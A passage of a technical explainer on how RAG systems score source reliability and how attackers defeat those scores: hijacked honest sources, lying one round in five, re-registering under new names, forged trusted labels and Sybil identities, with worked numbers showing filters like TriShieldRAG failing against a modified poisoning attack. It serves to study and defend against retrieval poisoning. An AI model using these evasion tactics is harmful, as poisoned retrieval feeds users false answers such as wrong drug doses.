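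## What happens when a source changes its behaviour or its identity?

A reliability score uses a source's past as evidence about its next document. That evidence misleads if an attacker takes over an honest source, if a source lies only occasionally, or if someone else is using its name. The published results for SecureCollaRAG don't cover these cases, because Wang and colleagues treat each source as permanently benign or malicious. Their convergence proof doesn't apply to a source that keeps switching between the two, because the source's average credibility never settles.

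### When an honest source turns

Suppose B1 has sent only good documents for 100 rounds when an attacker takes over its account and starts sending only bad ones. Each round counts as one verdict. Under the beta rule, B1's score is 101/102 at the takeover and 101/(102 + s) after s bad rounds, so the score first falls below 0.5 after 101 bad rounds. If B1 had sent good documents for 10,000 rounds, the same fall would take 10,001 bad rounds.

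With exponential smoothing at a retention of 0.9, only seven bad rounds bring a source's score below 0.5, because 0.9^7 is 0.478. The length of its good record makes almost no difference. At five documents a round, an attacker can still send 35 documents before the score falls that far.

Faster forgetting shortens this period but has two drawbacks, which the table shows. The last column is the standard deviation of an honest source's score if the server accepts 81.8 per cent of its documents.

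| Rule | Bad rounds until a fully trusted source falls below 0.5 | Good rounds until a fully distrusted source rises above 0.5 | Chance variation in an honest source's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, retention 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Smoothing, retention 0.9 | 7 | 7 | 0.09 |
| Smoothing, retention 0.99 | 69 | 69 | 0.03 |
| Beta, after 100 rounds | 101 | 101 | 0.04 |

Discounting past rounds makes scores noisy. With a retention of 0.5, a single rejected document halves the score, so this honest source would be below 0.5 after 18 per cent of rounds. Discounting also lets a dishonest source recover quickly. With a retention of 0.9, M1 could lie until its score was close to zero, then get back above 0.5 by sending good documents for seven rounds.

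SecureCollaRAG might react more slowly than plain smoothing, because a source's score also influences how the network rates that source's new documents. In the strong feedback loop described earlier, the score of a source that had earned a 1 would never fall below 0.90.

### Detecting the change directly

A server can keep a long record and run a separate test for sudden changes. A standard one is the cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Using the likelihood ratios from the example of Wald's test, the server multiplies a running figure by 3.92 for each rejected document and divides it by 2.85 for each accepted one. If the figure falls below 1, the server resets it to 1, so a long good record can't offset later rejections. The server raises an alarm when the figure reaches 99.

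Four rejections in a row are enough to trigger the alarm. If a source's acceptance rate drops from 0.818 to 0.287, the alarm comes after about seven verdicts on average. An honest source sets it off by chance about once in 500 verdicts. With six honest sources and one verdict per source per round, the server would get a false alarm about every 85 rounds. These figures assume that verdicts are independent. An honest source with a run of related documents could trigger false alarms more often.

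An alarm shows that the verdicts have changed but not why. If B2 is the first hospital to replace the old limit of 60 mg with the new one of 40 mg, its documents will contradict everyone else's. Kumar and Sahaym point out that several published attacks disguise a false claim as a correction or an update. They planned a test with genuine updates but dropped it for lack of computing time, so their results don't show how well filters distinguish genuine updates from false ones. A server could hold the changed documents for a human to check, but this would delay true corrections as well as false ones.

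### Lying in one round out of five

An attacker can mix good and bad rounds instead of changing its behaviour permanently. Sun, Han and colleagues called this an on-off attack in their 2006 work on attacks against trust evaluation in computer networks.

Suppose M1 sends good documents for four rounds and bad ones in the fifth, over and over. With a retention of 0.9, its score eventually repeats the same cycle. If x is the score just after a bad round, then

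x = 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^4 × (1 − x))

which gives x = 0.756. The score climbs to 0.840 over the next four rounds and then drops back. The average score of benign sources in SecureCollaRAG's medical test under adaptive tampering, 0.818, lies inside this range. A threshold high enough to exclude M1 would therefore exclude many honest sources too. Even if M1 lied in one round out of three, its score would never fall below 0.63, which is still above the midpoint of 0.5525 between the benign and malicious averages.

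M1 could also put one false document among the five it sends in every round. If the server gave the false document a credibility of 0 and the others 1, the score would stay at 0.8 without any cycle. Page's test would not help against the one-in-five pattern either, because with one verdict per round, a single rejection raises the running figure to 3.92 and two acceptances bring it back to 1.

### Remembering bad behaviour for longer

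Sun and colleagues proposed that a system should remember bad behaviour longer than good behaviour. Kumar and Sahaym's trust rule already does this. In their rule, a higher score means a worse record, and a newcomer starts at 0.343.

If one in five of M1's documents is poisoned and reviewers catch them all, M1's score settles at 0.50, well above a new source's. If both counts faded at the same rate, the score would settle at 0.20, and the filter would be more lenient with M1 than with a new source.

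As before, the rule penalises honest sources when reviewers wrongly reject their documents. If reviewers wrongly rejected 18.2 per cent of B1's documents, B1's score would settle at 0.47, almost as bad as M1's 0.50. The rule works only if reviewers make mistakes far less often than attackers lie.

It also makes recovery slower. Suppose a source with a long clean record sends 50 poisoned documents after a takeover, and its owner then regains control. The source needs 118 clean documents to get back to a newcomer's score. If both counts kept 98 per cent of their old value, it would need 31. A server could instead delete the verdicts from the takeover, but it would have to establish when the takeover began and ended, and an attacker could falsely claim a takeover to get its own verdicts deleted.

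### Counting the harm at stake

M1 can also choose which questions to lie about. Suppose it answers 40 harmless questions and 10 questions about drug doses, and lies only about the doses. An ordinary average gives it a score of 40/50 = 0.80. If each verdict on a dose counts ten times as much as a verdict on a harmless question, its score is 40/140 = 0.29. An honest source with one wrong dose would score 130/140 = 0.93.

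Weighting by harm makes the score noisier, because it depends mostly on fewer verdicts. These 50 verdicts carry about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones, and one mistaken verdict on a dose lowers an honest source's score by seven points instead of two. Someone also has to set the weights, and they may give too little weight to a question that looks harmless but turns out to matter.

The server can also use harm to decide how strict to be with each document. Kumar and Sahaym tested this on legal documents, with poisoned texts padded to a normal length. They lowered the blocking threshold according to how much worse it would be to accept a poisoned document than to block a clean one. This cut the share of poisoned documents accepted from 6.3 to 3.6 per cent, but raised the share of clean documents blocked from 4.1 to 8.1 per cent. The new threshold made no difference in 12 of their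 26 test conditions, often because the filter's scores were all close to 0 or 1.

### A few false pages in a good source

A source can be reliable overall even if a few of its documents are false. Suppose an attacker has edited ten pages of a 10,000-page encyclopaedia. If the server fetches pages at random and judges them all correctly, the encyclopaedia's score settles near 0.999. That is accurate for the encyclopaedia as a whole, but it doesn't help a user whose question leads to one of the ten edited pages.

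The PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions succeeded with five poisoned texts per question among nearly 2.7 million passages. If all those passages counted as one source, the five texts for one question would lower the source's average document credibility from 1 to 0.999998, a difference too small for any update rule to turn into a useful warning.

A good record can even make the false page more dangerous if the server filters trusted sources less strictly. In the earlier example of Kumar and Sahaym's system, the filter accepts a newcomer's document if its estimated chance of being poisoned is below 16.7 per cent. A better record raises this limit, but the system caps it at 44.4 per cent. Without a cap, the limit for a source with a perfect record could approach 100 per cent, and the filter would accept nearly anything from it.

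Kumar and Sahaym also tested an attack in which the poisoned documents came from a source that had already built up a good record. The attacker had tuned the documents to get past the filter, which missed 97.7 per cent of them without source trust and all of them with the good record added. Because the filter was missing nearly all of them anyway, the test is little guide to how much a good record could weaken a filter that worked.

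One remedy is to keep separate scores for smaller units, such as pages, sections or authors, but each unit then has less evidence. If 1,000 verdicts on the encyclopaedia are spread evenly over 100 authors, each author has ten, well below the 33 needed under Hoeffding's inequality for a gap of 0.531. An author who has written only one page may never have enough verdicts.

Another option is to check every document's content, whatever its source's reputation. A good check could catch the false page the first time the server fetched it, but it would slow every query and sometimes make mistakes. Kumar and Sahaym timed several filters on an ordinary desktop processor. Their own filter took about 12 milliseconds per query without source trust, while their version of ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check took 7.3 seconds and blocked 42 per cent of clean documents on average. More computing power wouldn't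 help if the false page is fluent and plausible and no other source covers the subject, because the server would have nothing to compare it with.

### Returning under a new name

So far, each source has kept the same name. If M1 can drop a bad record by opening a new account, it never has to accept a score lower than the one newcomers receive.

Suppose the server uses M1's documents only while M1's score is at least 0.5525, and M1's bad documents have an average credibility of 0.287. If new sources start at 1, one of the two starting values Wang and colleagues give, M1's score is still 0.563 after nine bad rounds. M1 could send bad documents indefinitely without falling below the threshold by taking a new name every nine rounds.

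With a lower starting score, M1 must send good documents for longer before the server trusts it. If new sources start at 0.5 and good documents have an average credibility of 0.818, M1 needs two good rounds to become trusted, and one bad round then takes its score back below the threshold. If new sources start at 0.1, M1 needs ten good rounds before the server will trust it for one bad round. Honest new sources have to wait just as long. A specialist source with useful documents for only one query in fifty would wait 500 queries, and users would go without those documents in the meantime.

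In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick studied a game in which players meet repeatedly and can change their names for free. They found that cooperation requires newcomers to accept some poor treatment before others trust them, and that no other arrangement does much better. In their view, free names make this treatment unavoidable. Charging for names, or giving each person a single name that they can't replace, can reduce it.

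Harsh scoring gives honest sources a reason to change names too. An honest source that has a worse score than a newcomer, as can happen under Kumar and Sahaym's rule, would do better to open a new account. The server would then lose the source's real history and find it harder to distinguish between honest and malicious sources that restart.

### A trusted name on a false document

An attacker may not need to build a record at all if it can borrow one. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a defence with three stages. The first screens each document for suspicious wording, the second ranks the remaining documents by trust, and the third has three language models from different companies answer the question and vote. The trust score in the second stage is

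trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

The provenance score is 1 for a source on a trusted list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for one labelled poisoned. Consistency measures how many of a document's words also appear in the other retrieved documents, and relevance is the retriever's score. The system drops any document that scores below 0.35.

A document with a trusted label scores at least 0.45, even if its consistency and relevance are both zero. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the second stage will never drop a correctly labelled document from a trusted source, provided nobody has forged the label. If M1 could send its claim of 400 mg under B2's name, the same guarantee would protect M1's document. The formula can also keep a document labelled as poisoned if it matches the query and the other documents closely enough, since such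 a document can score up to 0.045 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.595.

The experiments gave every injected document the poisoned label and treated the genuine passages as coming from unknown sources. This put genuine passages 0.18 ahead on trust before any other factor was counted. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that this labelling is unrealistic, because it assumes the system can already recognise the attacker's documents. If the attacker forged a trusted label, the false documents would instead be 0.225 ahead.

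Even with this advantage, the defence failed against a small change in the attack. The attacker stopped placing the target question at the start of each document and gave the documents ordinary titles. The table shows attack success rates in per cent:

| Questions and attack | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original attack | 79 | 1 |
| Natural Questions, changed attack | 56 | 62 |
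| HotpotQA, original attack | 89 | 10 |
| HotpotQA, changed attack | 86 | 85 |

The first stage blocked none of the 500 changed documents in the Natural Questions test. It had blocked the original versions because the repeated question gave each of them a suspicion score of exactly 0.5, which was the threshold for blocking.

The later stages sometimes made matters worse. When the three language models disagree, the system discards the least trusted third of the documents and searches again. If false documents have the highest trust, this step removes the true ones. Even in a test on 100 questions with no poisoned documents, it discarded a genuine document in 11 cases because the models had phrased the same answer differently.

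A server can make forgery harder by ignoring any label that a document carries and recording which account sent it. Kumar and Sahaym assume this kind of arrangement, in which a separate service confirms each source's identity. Digital signatures can identify senders across organisations and show that nobody has altered a document since it was sent, but they don't show that the document is true. An attacker who steals B2's signing key can also sign false documents as B2. Requiring signatures excludes honest suppliers that have no way to sign, such as small websites.

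If TriShieldRAG lowered the weight of provenance from 0.45 to 0.30, a trusted label alone would no longer be enough to keep a document in. However, the system could then drop a genuine document from a trusted specialist because it shared few words with the other documents.

### Many names at once

An operator can also run several identities at the same time. Douceur (2002) called this the Sybil attack. He argued that, under realistic conditions, a system can't rule it out without a central authority to vouch for identities, because one operator with enough resources can always pose as several.

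In the ten-source example, four malicious sources face six honest ones. If their operator opens three more accounts, seven of the thirteen sources are malicious, and SecureCollaRAG's assumption of an honest majority no longer holds. The operator can build good scores for the new accounts by having them send true documents copied from public sites before they start sending false ones. The accounts' records then look like independent evidence, although one operator produced them all.

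Extra identities are useful to an attacker even without a majority, because each can add documents to the set that the model reads. Mohanty and colleagues measured the effect on 100 of the Natural Questions, using the changed attack and varying the number of false documents among the five retrieved:

| False documents among five | Attack success rate | Average agreement between the three models |
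|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when nearly all the answers were wrong. They came from three companies but read the same documents, so they made the same mistake.

Mohanty and colleagues expected their consistency measure to favour true documents until more than half of the retrieved documents were false. On Natural Questions, it began to favour false documents when they made up about 21 per cent of those retrieved, because texts written to support the same claim share many words. The threshold was 25 per cent on HotpotQA and 56 per cent on MS MARCO. An attacker may therefore need to supply only two of five retrieved documents, and a server's operator can find the threshold for their own collection only by measuring it.

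Requiring verified identities makes each account harder to obtain. Verification works well for hospitals, which a regulator has already registered, but poorly for open websites. It also gives attackers more reason to steal existing accounts. Kumar and Sahaym leave the problem of fake identities to whoever does the verification, and they ran no test with fake identities. They cite a benchmark for this problem, Lee and Kim's *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026).

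### Limiting influence to what a source has earned

*The Influence Limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a method for recommender systems that caps the damage each participant can do at what it has already contributed, plus a small starting allowance. The method doesn't try to identify malicious participants.

Applied to the drug example, the server would keep a forecast, p, of the probability that a claim such as "the maximum dose is 40 mg" is true. Sources report in turn, and each proposes its own probability, q. A source with reputation R moves the forecast only part of the way:

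new forecast = (1 − β) × p + β × q, where β is the smaller of R and 1

When the truth becomes known, the server compares the source's proposal with the forecast it found:

new R = R + β × (error of p − error of q)

A forecast's error is its squared distance from the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a new source has a reputation of 0.01 and proposes changing the forecast for a true claim from 0.5 to 0.9. This would reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.01, so the source's reputation grows by the difference, 24 per cent. If it is equally helpful every time, its reputation passes 1 after 22 rounds, and from then on the server adopts its proposals in full.

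The rule guarantees that a source can never do more total damage to the forecasts than its starting reputation, for two reasons. First, a source can't lose more than its whole reputation in a single round, because β is never larger than R and errors lie between 0 and 1. Second, because the error is a squared distance, moving the forecast a fraction β of the way towards a bad proposal does at most β times the damage of adopting it in full, and the source loses exactly β times that full damage in reputation. A source that starts at 0.01 therefore can't add more than 0.01 to the total error over any number of rounds, after subtracting the improvements it made. A thousand such identities can't add more than 10, equivalent to turning ten perfect forecasts into completely wrong ones.

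A source that only repeats the server's current forecast earns nothing, so copying what others have already said doesn't build a reputation. But an honest source also earns nothing for confirming that forecast, and a newcomer with valuable information has little effect at first. Resnick and Sami accept this loss of information in exchange for the guarantee, and show that the loss is limited for each source.

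The guarantee doesn't prevent betrayal by a source that has been useful. After 100 rounds like the one in the example, a source would have a reputation of about 20, so it could then replace a correct forecast with a completely wrong one about 20 times. The server would still count its contributions as balancing its damage, even if the early rounds were about harmless facts and the later ones about drug doses. The server could scale each error by the harm at stake, so that reputation earned on trivial questions would give a source little influence on dangerous ones, but this would also limit the influence of honest sources that mostly answer trivial questions.

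The method also needs the truth after each forecast and a limit on the number of identities, and RAG systems often have neither. The guarantee covers the error of the forecast, but users see an answer, which can flip after a very small change in the forecast. Suppose the forecast for a true claim is 0.51 and the server gives whichever answer is more likely. Two new identities that start at 0.01 and both propose 0 would lower the forecast to just under 0.50. This would add only about 0.01 to the squared error, but the server would give the wrong answer.
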